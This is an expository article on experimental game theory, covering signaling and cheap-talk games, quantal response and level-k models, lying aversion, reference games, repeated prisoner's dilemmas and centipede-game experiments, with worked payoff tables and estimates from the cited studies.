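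The table shows how this can happen. The game follows one of Brandts and Holt's designs. The sender is equally likely to be type A or type B and sends message I or S. The receiver responds with C, D or E. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

| | I, then C | I, then D | I, then E | S, then C | S, then D | S, then E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 35 | 45, 90 | 15, 15 | 100, 30 |
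| Type B | 30, 30 | 30, 45 | 30, 0 | 45, 0 | 0, 30 | 0, 15 |

In one equilibrium, both types send S and earn 45. The receiver responds to S with C and would respond to I with D. The intuitive criterion excludes this equilibrium. Type B always gets 30 from I, so it cannot gain by switching, but type A could get 50. A receiver who sees I should therefore infer that the sender is type A and respond with E, which would lead type A to switch to I. The other equilibrium, in which both types send I and earn 30, satisfies the criterion.

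The AQRE path leads to the first equilibrium, the one that the criterion excludes:

| λ per point | Type A sends S | Type B sends S | Probability that I came from type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 63% | 46% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 53% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 74% | 7% |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | 95% | under 1% |

When the receiver is likely to answer S with C and I with D, type A loses 45 points by sending I, and type B loses only 15. Mistakes that lose fewer points are more common, so the few I messages come mostly from type B, and D is the right response to them. The intuitive criterion depends on which type could conceivably gain from an unexpected message, whereas an AQRE depends on which type loses less by sending it.

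The two approaches agree in the game of Banks and colleagues described above. Type 1 loses one point by switching from the first message to the second, and type 2 loses three, so mistakes come mostly from type 1, and the receiver's response to type 1 makes the switch unprofitable. At λ = 2, type 1 sends the first message 63% of the time and type 2 sends it 98% of the time, and both shares approach 100% as λ rises. The preference for intuitive equilibria in that experiment is therefore weak evidence that people reason as the criterion requires.

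AQRE also predicts that splitting a decision into steps can change what people choose, although standard theory usually treats the two versions as the same decision. Suppose that A, B and C all pay the same. A logit chooser who picks one of the three directly takes A a third of the time. If the same person first decides whether to take A, and only then chooses between B and C, AQRE predicts A half the time. In 1994, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson had people play games that differed only in such details of presentation, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the differences AQRE predicts fit some of the results.

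A competing explanation of signaling data is that receivers draw the wrong inferences from messages. In *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2025), players underestimate how much other people's actions depend on what those people know. After a message, a "cursed" receiver's belief is a weighted average of the prior, with weight χ, and the correct Bayesian belief. The paper's *Supplemental Appendix* analyzes another of Brandts and Holt's games, in which C is the best response to message S whenever the receiver thinks type A at least 2/7 likely. The prior probability of type A is one half, so the receiver's belief that the sender is type A never drops below χ/2, and a receiver whose χ exceeds 4/7 answers S with C whatever the senders do. This rules out the equilibrium in which both types send I, which requires the receiver to answer S with D and is the intuitive equilibrium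 in this game too.

### Talk that costs nothing

Education takes money and effort, but economists also study signaling games in which the message itself has no effect on payoffs, which they call cheap talk. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the further the two players' interests diverge in such games, the less the sender can convey in equilibrium. There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them.

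Cai and Wang tested this theory in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003). The sender learns the state s, which is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and names one or more of these numbers. The receiver then chooses an action a from 1 to 9. The receiver earns 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points, and the sender earns 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4. The receiver therefore wants the action to match the state, and the sender wants it to be higher by d. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each d tested.

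| d | What the sender reveals | Correlation of state and action | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The state | 1.00 | 110.0 |
| 1.2 | Whether the state is at most 3 | 0.87 | 95.4 |
| 2 | Whether the state is 1 | 0.71 | 87.4 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 71.6 |

As d rose, messages conveyed less information and receivers relied on them less, and average payoffs were close to the equilibrium values. But at every d where equilibrium predicts less than full communication, senders revealed more and receivers trusted messages more than predicted, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. At d = 4, where messages should carry no information, the true state when senders sent the message "5" was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, 7 in 6% and 9 in 5%.

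That message is distorted but useful. The average state when senders sent it was 3.25, and a receiver who knew these frequencies and chose 3 would earn about 80 points on average, compared with 70 for one who ignored the message and chose 5. The pattern persisted when the payoffs or permitted messages changed and when senders saw only a noisy signal of the state, and it showed no sign of fading over 31 rounds.

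### Levels of exaggeration

Level-k models need a different starting point in cheap-talk games. If a level-0 sender picks messages at random, a receiver who expects this ignores them, and a sender who expects to be ignored has no reason to prefer any message. Nothing changes at higher levels because the random sender is already playing the babbling equilibrium. Crawford therefore proposed in 2003 that level-0 senders tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe them.

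Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, built the ladder for a game in which states, messages and actions all run from 1 to 5, and the sender wants an action b above the state. A level-k sender best responds to level k−1 receivers, and a level-k receiver best responds to senders of the same number. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, list the resulting choices for b = 1:

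| | Sender's message in states 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Receiver's action after messages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Level-1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Level-2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Level-3 (equilibrium) | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |

In state 2, the sender wants action 3. A level-0 sender says 2. A level-1 sender expects to be believed and says 3. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts one from the message, so a level-2 sender says 4 to get action 3. This reasoning reaches the most informative equilibrium after three steps. A sender's level is clear only in low states, because in states 4 and 5 every sender above level-0 says 5.

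In this level-k model, overcommunication comes from people at the lower levels, whose exaggerated messages still rise with the state. Cai and Wang classified about 75% of their subjects as one of the model's types. The estimated mix of types, with some random noise added, reproduced both the observed correlations and the average payoffs. Average payoffs look like equilibrium because people at different levels meet at random, and the gains and losses from the mismatches roughly cancel. Cai and Wang also fitted a logit AQRE to the same data, and it explained the communication patterns well too, so their choice data alone do not show which of the two models is right.

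### Watching senders' eyes

Wang and colleagues tracked senders' eyes as well as their choices. Every four milliseconds, a camera recorded where the sender was looking on a screen of payoffs. It also measured the sender's pupil size, since pupils widen under stress and mental effort. Each session had 45 rounds, and in each round b was 0, 1 or 2 and partners were matched at random. The experimenters never mentioned deception.

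When b was 0, senders almost always told the truth. When b was positive, they reported state 1, the lowest, in only 8% of 208 rounds, although that state occurs a fifth of the time on average. Messages were again more informative than in equilibrium.

Senders looked at their own payoffs more than the receiver's and spent too much time on the row of payoffs for the true state, as one would expect of people who fail to put themselves in the position of a receiver who doesn't know the state. Their gaze also matched the levels estimated for them. Senders whose messages suggested level-1 tended to look at the payoffs from the action b above the state, and those at other levels looked at the actions in their own chain of reasoning. An AQRE has no such chain, so it gives no reason to expect this match. The match is the best evidence from these experiments that the levels correspond to something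 people do.

When a message was further from the truth, the sender's pupils widened more just before and after sending it. Guilt or the effort of working out how far to exaggerate could cause this. Wang and colleagues lean towards effort, since guilt alone would not explain why people at different levels of reasoning look at different payoffs.

They then used messages and gaze together to predict the state the sender had seen. These predictions were right about twice as often as would be possible in equilibrium. With them, receivers could have earned 16% to 21% more than they did, about 60% of the largest possible improvement. This gain is hypothetical, because no receiver saw the gaze data, and senders might look elsewhere if they knew that receivers could see it.

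### A simpler game

Hsieh and Wang repeated the experiment in Taiwan with 118 students, without eye-tracking. Each pair of strangers played 20 rounds with five states and then 40 rounds with three. With three states and b = 1, a level-1 sender says 2, 3 and 3 in states 1, 2 and 3, and a level-2 sender always says 3, which is also the babbling equilibrium.

In the larger game, 39% of senders were level-1, compared with 25% in the smaller game. Level-0 senders made up 12% to 14% in both, leaving just under half at level-2 in the larger game and a little over 60% in the smaller. Behavior in the smaller game was also closer to equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang conclude that people reason less deeply, or expect others to, when a game is complicated.

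Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. Everyone played the smaller game second, after 20 rounds of practice, so experience might explain the shift. The level-2 group in the smaller game also includes anyone who reasons further, since players at higher levels send the same message as level-2 players there.

### Reasoning or honesty?

A truthful level-0 sender behaves the same way as a person who dislikes lying. If messages are informative because senders are honest, level 0 measures morals instead of reasoning. The economist Uri Gneezy reported in 2005 that people avoid selfish choices that require a lie, even when they would accept the same division of money without one. Theorists have since shown that adding a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model also produces overcommunication.

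Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. In its main task, the sender learns whether a color is blue or green, each equally likely, and can say that it is blue, that it is green, or that it is one or the other. The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z, and the choice and the color determine what each player earns:

| Receiver's choice | If the color is blue | If the color is green |
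|---|---|---|
| X | Both earn 80 | Sender earns 30, receiver 10 |
| Y | Both earn 10 | Sender earns 10, receiver 80 |
| Z | Both earn 50 | Both earn 50 |

In equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver always chooses Z. If receivers believed what they heard, a sender who saw green would say "blue" and get 30 rather than say "green" and get 10.

But truthful messages can be selfish here. A sender who expects to be taken literally does best by saying "blue" after seeing blue, which earns 80. After seeing green, the same sender does best by saying "either", because a receiver who takes this literally chooses Z, which pays 50. Both messages are true, and a receiver who works out the pattern can infer the color from them. Such a receiver answers "either" with Y, and a sender who foresees that will say "blue" in both cases. Low levels of reasoning thus produce true and informative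 messages even when senders don't value honesty.

To learn what subjects expected, the researchers had pairs of people in the same role advise each other on how to play, with money at stake to encourage sincere advice. Each subject also played a second game, about announcing intentions, and did a task in which they reported private information to the experimenter, with no other player involved. An honest person should tell the truth in that task too. Subjects also knew whether a round would count toward their opponent's earnings, so generosity should have affected their choices only in rounds that did.

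Most senders who told the truth in the main task were best responding to their own stated beliefs, which rarely matched the equilibrium. Subjects' truthfulness towards the experimenter barely predicted their truthfulness in the games, and they behaved no differently when their opponent's money was at stake. People overcommunicated about the color but not about their intentions. In the second game, a smaller majority of senders best responded to their beliefs.

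Lafky and colleagues conclude that uneven reasoning is the main cause of overcommunication. They cite an earlier estimation that allowed for both honesty and limited reasoning and also gave more weight to reasoning. This evidence concerns only the relative importance of the two, and it comes from games in which telling the truth often does not lower the sender's payoff. Honesty might matter more where each lie is plain and profitable. Senders can also deceive by telling the truth. Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that many truthful senders expected the receiver not to believe them and told the truth for that reason. A count of true messages would record this reasoning as honesty.

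In disclosure games, a sender may keep silent but can't lie. Standard theory predicts that nearly every sender discloses. The sender with the best news discloses it, so silence suggests worse news, which gives the next-best sender a reason to disclose, and so on down. In experiments, senders with middling news often stay silent. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report that a level-k model matches this pattern, because players in the model follow the chain for only a few steps. A dislike of lying can't explain the silence, since nobody in these games can lie. Limited reasoning predicts more communication than standard theory does in cheap talk, and less in disclosure games.

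### Reference games

Psychologists who study language use similar levels of reasoning to model conversations in which both sides want the listener to understand. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published an experiment with what they called language games, now usually called reference games. In these games, a speaker must pick out one of several objects with a single word, and a listener must guess which object the speaker means.

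Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A literal listener considers only what the word means and gives each blue object a probability of one half. A speaker one level up chooses words in proportion to the literal listener's probability of guessing correctly, raised to a power α. "Blue" and "square" identify the blue square equally well, so a speaker who means that object says each half the time. "Circle" identifies the blue circle with certainty, so with α = 1 a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only a third of the time. A listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

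This speaker follows a logit rule in which the payoff is the logarithm of the listener's probability of being right, so α is a rationality parameter like λ. With α = 4, the listener's 60% becomes 89%. The recursion depth is the number of times speaker and listener reason about each other, and the literal listener corresponds to the credulous level-0 receiver.

Frank and Goodman asked people online to divide an imaginary $100 in bets among the objects, according to how likely the speaker was to mean each one. They asked other people which object a speaker would be likely to mean in general, to allow for some objects being more eye-catching. A model with one step of reasoning and α = 1, which used the second group's answers as its starting probabilities, predicted the average bets almost perfectly.

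A good fit to averages doesn't determine how deeply people reason, because increasing either depth or α can produce the same prediction. In the example, a second round of reasoning between speaker and listener with α = 1 raises the probability of the blue square from 60% to 64%. A single round with α = 1.32 also gives 64%. A researcher with data from this one display could not tell a deeper reasoner from a more precise one.

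In 2016, Michael Franke and Judith Degen tested people on displays that take different numbers of reasoning steps to solve. They compared a model in which everyone reasons to the same depth with one in which depth varies from person to person. The data favored the second model, more clearly for listeners than for speakers. A single depth fitted to everyone may therefore be an average that matches few individuals.

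### Learning about other people's levels

Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy were designed for games with a single simultaneous move. When players move several times, each move is a clue to how the other person thinks. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) introduced the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, in which players start with the usual beliefs about how many others are at each lower level and update them by Bayes' rule as they watch the others move. Level-0 players choose at random at every decision point.

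Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, applied the model to the dirty-faces game, an old logic puzzle. Each of two players has a face that is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and sees only the other's face. An announcer tells both that at least one face is dirty. In each period, each player either claims to have a dirty face or waits. A player earns money for a correct claim and loses more for a wrong one.

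A player who sees a clean face immediately knows that her own is dirty and claims. If Ann sees that Bob's face is dirty, she learns nothing about her own at first. But if Bob waits, he can't have seen a clean face, so in equilibrium Ann is certain that her face is dirty and claims in the second period.

In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, Ann's certainty depends on her level. If she is level-1, she thinks Bob acts at random, so his waiting never makes her more confident. If she is level-2 and τ is 1.5, she thinks Bob has a 40% chance of being level-0 and a 60% chance of being level-1. A level-0 Bob waits half the time whatever he sees, while a level-1 Bob waits only if Ann's face is dirty. The probability that Bob waits is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8 if Ann's face is dirty and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is clean. After one wait, Ann is 80% sure that her face is dirty. After a second wait,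 she is 87.5% sure, and her estimate of the chance that Bob is level-0 has fallen from 40% to 25%. Depending on the stakes, she may claim later than the equilibrium predicts or not at all.

In this model, how the experimenter collects choices should matter. Suppose players must commit in advance to a plan. In a two-period game, the plans are to claim in the first period, claim in the second, or never claim, so a level-0 player who picks one at random waits in the first period two thirds of the time instead of half. Bob's waiting is then weaker evidence, and a level-2 Ann who sees it is only 76% sure. Standard theory treats the two versions as the same game, as does the ordinary cognitive hierarchy, in which players choose among plans from the start.

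Lin found that the dynamic hierarchy model fitted data from Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan's dirty-faces experiment better than the ordinary one, but not significantly better or worse than AQRE. Lin (2025) then ran a new experiment with both versions of the game, choosing the payoffs and probabilities to make the predicted difference as informative as possible. People behaved significantly differently in the two versions, in line with the dynamic model, as Lin's 2024 thesis also reports. This counts against the ordinary hierarchy and standard equilibrium, but less strongly against AQRE, which also predicts that the version matters. The size of the effect AQRE predicts depends on λ and the payoffs, as *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) explains for a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop.

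## What do repeated and multi-stage games show?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Gill and Rosokha used the following payoffs for the row player in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, with R set at 32, 40 or 48 points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
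|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | 12 |
| Defect | 50 | 25 |

A level-1 player, who expects a random partner, defects because defecting earns 37.5 on average, while cooperating earns (R + 12)/2, which is at most 30. A level-2 player expects defection and also defects, as does everyone at higher levels. When levels are estimated one round at a time, a person who defects could therefore be at any level from 1 up.

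People often cooperate when they meet the same partner for many rounds, because each can punish the other later. Economists call such a series of rounds a supergame. A strategy in a supergame is a plan for every round that can depend on what has happened so far. Gill and Rosokha define levels of reasoning over these strategies.

### Levels of reasoning about whole strategies

In their experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 supergames, each against a randomly chosen partner. After every round the supergame continued with probability 0.75, so it lasted four rounds on average. At the start of each supergame, each student chose one of ten strategies, which the computer carried out.

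Three of the ten strategies defect in the first round. One of these always defects, and the other two then switch to grim or tit-for-tat. Grim cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, and tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move. Six start by cooperating. They include grim, tit-for-tat, more and less forgiving versions of the two, and unconditional cooperation. The tenth chooses at random in every round.

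In the first and last supergames, the students also estimated what share of people would choose each strategy, and earned money for accuracy. In the first supergame, they learned about this task only after choosing, so it could not affect their choice.

A level-0 player picks each of the ten strategies with equal probability, and a level-1 player best responds to a level-0 player. When R is 32, the best response is to always defect. When R is 48, it is lenient grim, which keeps cooperating after a single defection. A level-2 player who expects always-defect will also always defect. One who expects lenient grim can defect once and then cooperate, earning 50 + 3 × 48 = 194 points on average, compared with 192 from cooperating throughout. We can therefore infer little about how cooperative a player is from their level unless we also know the payoffs.

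### How much error to allow

Few people match these definitions exactly. In the first supergame, about a quarter of the students chose the best response to their stated beliefs, and about half chose a strategy that earned at least 95% as much. Gill and Rosokha's definitions therefore allow errors up to a tolerance η, measured as a share of the payoff. A strategy's error is the fraction of the best response's expected payoff that the student gives up. A belief's error is the fraction of the accuracy reward that a student would lose by reporting it if the level's predicted belief were true. For level-2, the predicted belief can be any mixture of strategies that come within η of a best response to uniform beliefs.

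Almost nobody fits either level if η is close to zero, and almost everybody fits both if it is large, so Gill and Rosokha choose the value that assigns the most people to exactly one level. That value was 0.113 in the first supergame and 0.118 in the last.

| | Level-1 only | Level-2 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supergame | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Last supergame | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

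Even at the most favorable tolerance, the method assigned a single level to only 35% of the students in the first supergame and 40% in the last. The researchers then placed students who fit both levels by lowering the tolerance for each one until that student's beliefs fit only one level. This wider classification puts 41.6% at level-1 and 27.7% at level-2 in the first supergame, and 28.9% and 37.1% in the last. The two methods differ on which level was more common at the start, but both show a shift towards level-2.

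The classification depends heavily on the stated beliefs. When R was 32, level-1 and level-2 players would both always defect. One student who always defected was certain that the others would too, and counted as level-2. Another also always defected but expected half of the others to do the same and half to play a strict version of tit-for-tat, and so fitted neither level.

### What predicts a higher level?

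Students took an 11-question test of reasoning with visual patterns. Among those assigned a single level, students who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be level-2 rather than level-1. Students were also 22 points more likely to be level-2 in the last supergame than in the first. Both effects were smaller in the wider classification but remained significant.

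The effect of experience, like falling guesses in the beauty contest, could reflect either deeper thinking or observation of other players. The number of students with beliefs close to uniform fell from 187 to 113, but students saw 24 partners' moves before they stated their final beliefs. When R is 32, a student who met many defectors might come to expect defection without taking a further step of reasoning. This doubt does not apply in the same way to the link with test scores, since Gill and Rosokha found no sign that the link changed with experience.

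The experiment also has limits that affect what a level means here:

- Gill and Rosokha did not estimate levels above 2. When R is 32, an exact level-3 player would have the same belief and make the same choice as a level-2 player, so the level-2 group may include people who reason further.
- Level-0 is a random draw from the researchers' list. A list with more strategies that start by defecting would change what a level-1 player expects and perhaps the best response. The list does include the eight strategies that earlier studies found to be most common.
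- An exact level-1 choice requires comparing all ten strategies' average payoffs. During five minutes of practice, students tested about 16 pairs of strategies on average, including repeats. Some may have chosen well by intuition.

People may also choose differently when they must commit to a strategy in advance, but earlier experiments found that the strategies they commit to resemble those estimated from round-by-round play.

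### Noise in carrying out a strategy

When players choose round by round, researchers have to infer their strategies. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the standard method in 2011. It is a mixture model like those for levels, but its types are strategies from a list that the researcher chooses. People carry out their strategy with occasional mistakes. The probability that a player takes the action the strategy prescribes is:

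β = 1/(1 + exp(−1/γ))

Here γ is the noise parameter. When γ is near zero, the player almost always follows the strategy, and as γ grows, the player's choice between the two actions approaches 50-50. If γ = 0.5, the probability β that the player follows the strategy in a given round is 88%, and the player follows it in all of four rounds 60% of the time. A sequence with m actions that match the strategy and n that don't has probability β^m (1 − β)^n. The researcher then estimates γ and the share of people who follow each strategy.

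The formula has the form of a logit rule but contains no payoffs, so a mistake is equally likely whether it loses many points or few. Suppose R is 48 and both players follow grim. A player who defects by mistake gets 50 points in that round and 25 in each later one, for an average total of 125 instead of 192. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates by mistake loses only 13 points. With γ = 0.5, both mistakes have a probability of 12%. With a logit rule and λ = 0.05 per point, the mistaken defection has a probability of about 3% and the mistaken cooperation about 34%.

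A small γ therefore means that people consistently follow some strategy on the list, even if that strategy earns little. For example, someone who always cooperates with a partner who always defects fits γ = 0 perfectly, but these choices would lower an estimate of λ. Unlike a QRE, the method makes no assumption about what players believe. If people follow a strategy that is missing from the list, the researcher will count some of their deliberate choices as mistakes.

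One such mistake against a grim player ends cooperation for the rest of the supergame. In experiments published in 2019 and 2022, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found that cognitive ability affects cooperation because more able people make fewer errors in carrying out their strategies. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, the computer carried out the strategies, so nobody could make these errors, and test scores did not predict cooperation. The scores did predict levels of reasoning. Together, the results suggest that ability affects both which strategy people choose and how well they carry it out.

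### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to either take the larger part of a sum of money, which ends the game, or pass. Robert Rosenthal introduced it in 1981, and McKelvey and Palfrey published the first experiments in 1992. The payoffs of their four-move version, in dollars, were:

| The game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
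| Second player takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At move 4, taking earns the second player $3.20 and passing earns $1.60. A first player who foresees this takes at move 3, and a second player who foresees that takes at move 2. By the same reasoning, called backward induction, the first player should take at move 1. Only 37 of the 662 games ended at move 1, and in 23 both players passed every time. These totals include games from a six-move version and a version with higher stakes.

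McKelvey and Palfrey explained these results in 1998 with AQRE, which adds independent noise to each decision. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, show how to work out the probabilities from the last move backwards. With λ = 1.70 per dollar, the estimate for the four-move game, the steps are as follows:

1. At move 4, taking pays $1.60 more than passing, so the second player takes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.70 × 1.60)), or 94%.
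2. At move 3, passing earns the first player 0.94 × $0.80 + 0.06 × $6.40, or about $1.15. Taking earns $1.60, so the first player takes 68% of the time.
3. At move 2, passing is worth about $1.25 to the second player, because the first player may pass again. Taking earns $0.80, so the second player takes only 32% of the time.
4. At move 1, passing is worth about $1.06 and taking $0.40, so the first player takes 25% of the time.

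A small chance of a mistake at the end of the game thus makes passing the better choice at the start. The next table compares these predictions with the 281 four-move games. The predictions in the last column also assume a small share of altruists, who always pass.

| Move | Players who took | AQRE | AQRE with altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 31.5% | 31.4% |
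| 3 | 64.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |

AQRE correctly predicts that players take more often as the game goes on, but it predicts too much taking at the first and last moves. A higher λ would improve one of these two predictions and worsen the other. A rival model, in which players follow the Nash equilibrium with a fixed probability and otherwise choose at random, fitted best when that probability was zero.

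With 4% altruists, a self-interested player has more reason to pass, because the partner might be an altruist. The model can then explain early passing with less noise, so the estimate of λ rises. McKelvey and Palfrey (2015), in *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*, gave corrected λ values of 3.31 in the four-move game and 1.33 in the six-move game, compared with 1.70 and 0.61 without altruists. Adding 3% or 4% of people who always pass roughly doubles the estimated precision of everyone else.

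Many first players also seem to have been too pessimistic about second players passing. Since 75.4% of second players took at move 4, passing at move 3 earned an average of 0.754 × $0.80 + 0.246 × $6.40 = $2.18, while taking earned $1.60. Still, first players took 64% of the time at move 3. No QRE with λ above zero fits this, because passing was the better option and in any such equilibrium they would pass more than half the time. But the 75.4% comes from only 57 games, and taking at move 3 would have been right if the true share were above about 86%.

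### Levels in the centipede game

Kawagoe and Takizawa explain passing without altruism or correct beliefs. In their account, a level-0 player picks at random among the possible plans, which are to take at one of the player's moves or always pass. For the four-move game, best responses give the following plans:

| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | Always pass | Take at move 4 |
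| Level-2 | Take at move 3 | Take at move 4 |
| Level-3 | Take at move 3 | Take at move 2 |
| Level-4 | Take at move 1 | Take at move 2 |

Their own list has level-2 second players take at move 2, but against someone who always passes, taking at move 4 earns $3.20 and taking at move 2 earns only $0.80. The first player needs four steps of reasoning to take at once, so few people should do it. A level-1 first player passes throughout for purely selfish reasons, because passing earns the most on average against a random partner, so passing is weak evidence of altruism.

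Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, compared this level-k model with AQRE on first-round data from seven earlier experiments. Level-k fitted best in six of them, and in most of these it also beat a version of AQRE with altruists. But its advantage is partly due to flexibility. For McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, level-k has four free parameters, three for the shares of the levels and one for noise, to fit five outcome frequencies that add up to 100%, so it reproduces them almost exactly. AQRE has only one free parameter, and the tests compared likelihoods without penalizing the extra ones. The four-move data also included only 29 first-round games, and the estimated shares changed greatly with the length of the game, with level-1 making up 48% in the four-move version and 7% in the six-move version.

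Games in which the total stays the same test altruism better. Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey ran a version in 1996 in which the players divided $3.20 equally at the first move and more and more unequally later. Altruists have no particular reason to pass in this game, yet only 28% of first-round games with six moves, and 37% with ten, ended at the first move. The ten-move game is the exception in which AQRE fitted better than level-k, but with λ = 0, which means every player is equally likely to take or pass at every move. This model predicts that 87.5% of games end within three moves, and 88% did.

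Raising all payoffs by the same factor doesn't change the prediction of exact level-k, but AQRE then predicts more precise play, as if λ had risen. In a three-player centipede game that Amnon Rapoport and colleagues published in 2003, the payoffs were in dollars in one experiment and in cents in another. The first player ended the game on the first move in 30% of the first-round games for dollars and 5% of those for cents. Each figure comes from about 20 games. Kawagoe and Takizawa acknowledge that level-k in its pure form cannot explain such a difference, and suggest that people may reason more deeply when more money is at stake.

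They also ran an experiment at two Japanese universities to test the level-0 assumption. They compared level-0 players who always pass, who toss a coin at each move, and who pick a plan at random. The random plan fitted best or tied for best, both when the total payoff grew and when it stayed the same. People played much the same way whether they chose a plan in advance or moved in turn, although everyone played the version with advance plans first.

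### Does play unravel with practice?

Westveld and Hoff studied how play changed as people played the four-move game up to ten times, each time with a new partner. Games shortened by about 0.07 moves with each repetition, or a little over half a move in total. This trend is small, but none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the order of play produced one as strong.

They then let λ differ between the two roles and grow with experience, which fitted the data much better than a single constant λ. The estimates were about 3.3 for first players and 1.1 for second players, with growth of about 3.4% per game. The low value for second players need not reflect carelessness, because some of them passed at move 4, which a model with self-interested players has to treat as a mistake. Westveld and Hoff suggest that adding altruists might improve the fit.

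Their model also shows that greater precision does not always bring play closer to backward induction. If second players choose almost at random, passing is the first player's best response, so a first player with a higher λ passes more often. Play moves towards taking at once only if both players become more precise, or expect the other to.

*A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013) explains the trend through beliefs. Each player chooses a level based on a guess about the other's level, and revises the guess after seeing how others have played. An infinite level corresponds to backward induction. The model accounts for why people stray further from backward induction in longer games and why play unravels towards it with repetition. In the similar dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, players instead learn about their opponent during a single game. Westveld and Hoff's rising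 λ and Ho and Su's rising levels both predict shorter games with practice, so the trend alone is not enough to choose between them.

Experiments with chess players suggest that how people play the centipede game depends on what they expect of their opponents. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that grandmasters always ended the game at the first move, and that people ended it earlier when they faced stronger opponents. Kawagoe and Takizawa doubt that chess skill is a good measure of backward induction, because chess players rely heavily on familiar positions. Steven Levitt and colleagues found in 2011 that people who used backward induction in other games did not necessarily use it in the centipede game.

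### One explanation for each person

The usual centipede games separate these explanations poorly because the models often predict the same choices. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) therefore used 16 versions in which the players' combined payoff grew, shrank, stayed constant or went up and down as the game continued. Each of the 151 participants played all 16 in the same role, chose in advance when to stop the game, and learned nothing about others' choices until the end of the experiment.

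Evidence from a single game could have been very misleading. In one game with a growing total, 4% of first players took at once, and in one with a shrinking total, 64% did. The 64% may not have used backward induction, because level-2, level-3 and altruistic players would make the same choice in that game.

The researchers fitted a mixture model in which each person follows one rule in all 16 games but sometimes makes errors. They tried one version in which a person who makes an error picks any option at random, and another in which errors that reduce a person's payoff more are rarer. The table shows the estimated percentage of people following each rule after the researchers dropped rules that fit almost nobody.

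| | Random errors | Costly errors rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | 8 | 11 |
| Level-1 | 31 | 43 |
| Level-2 | 21 | 8 |
| Level-3 | 11 | 6 |
| QRE | 27 | 29 |
| Aim for one's own largest possible payoff | 3 | 3 |

Under either assumption, level-k describes around 60% of people and QRE a little under 30%, but the division among the levels depends strongly on how the researchers treat errors. Pure altruism and a pure dislike of inequality each accounted for at most 3% in the full model. When the researchers allowed people to care only partly about others, about 14% fell into these groups, but most of their predicted choices matched those of selfish players who use backward induction.

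Even the best-fitting rules describe people's choices only loosely. If errors are assumed to be random, level-1 players had an estimated error rate of 60%, but a quarter of those errors matched the rule by chance. They therefore followed the rule in about 55% of their choices, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. People who used backward induction followed their rule 77% of the time.

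The QRE group also fits awkwardly in a mixture model. QRE assumes that players know how others behave, but the researchers computed the equilibrium as if everyone were a QRE player with the same λ, when nearly three quarters of the people followed other rules. The choices of people in this group look like noisy responses to that hypothetical population, so being classified as a QRE player does not show that a person's beliefs were correct.

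Iriberri and colleagues also added a flexible version of McKelvey and Palfrey's idea, that selfish players pass early because they might be facing an altruist, to the mixture. It accounted for 11% of people, mainly by reducing the shares of level-1 and level-2. But people in this group would have to believe that 68% of others were altruists, when hardly any were.

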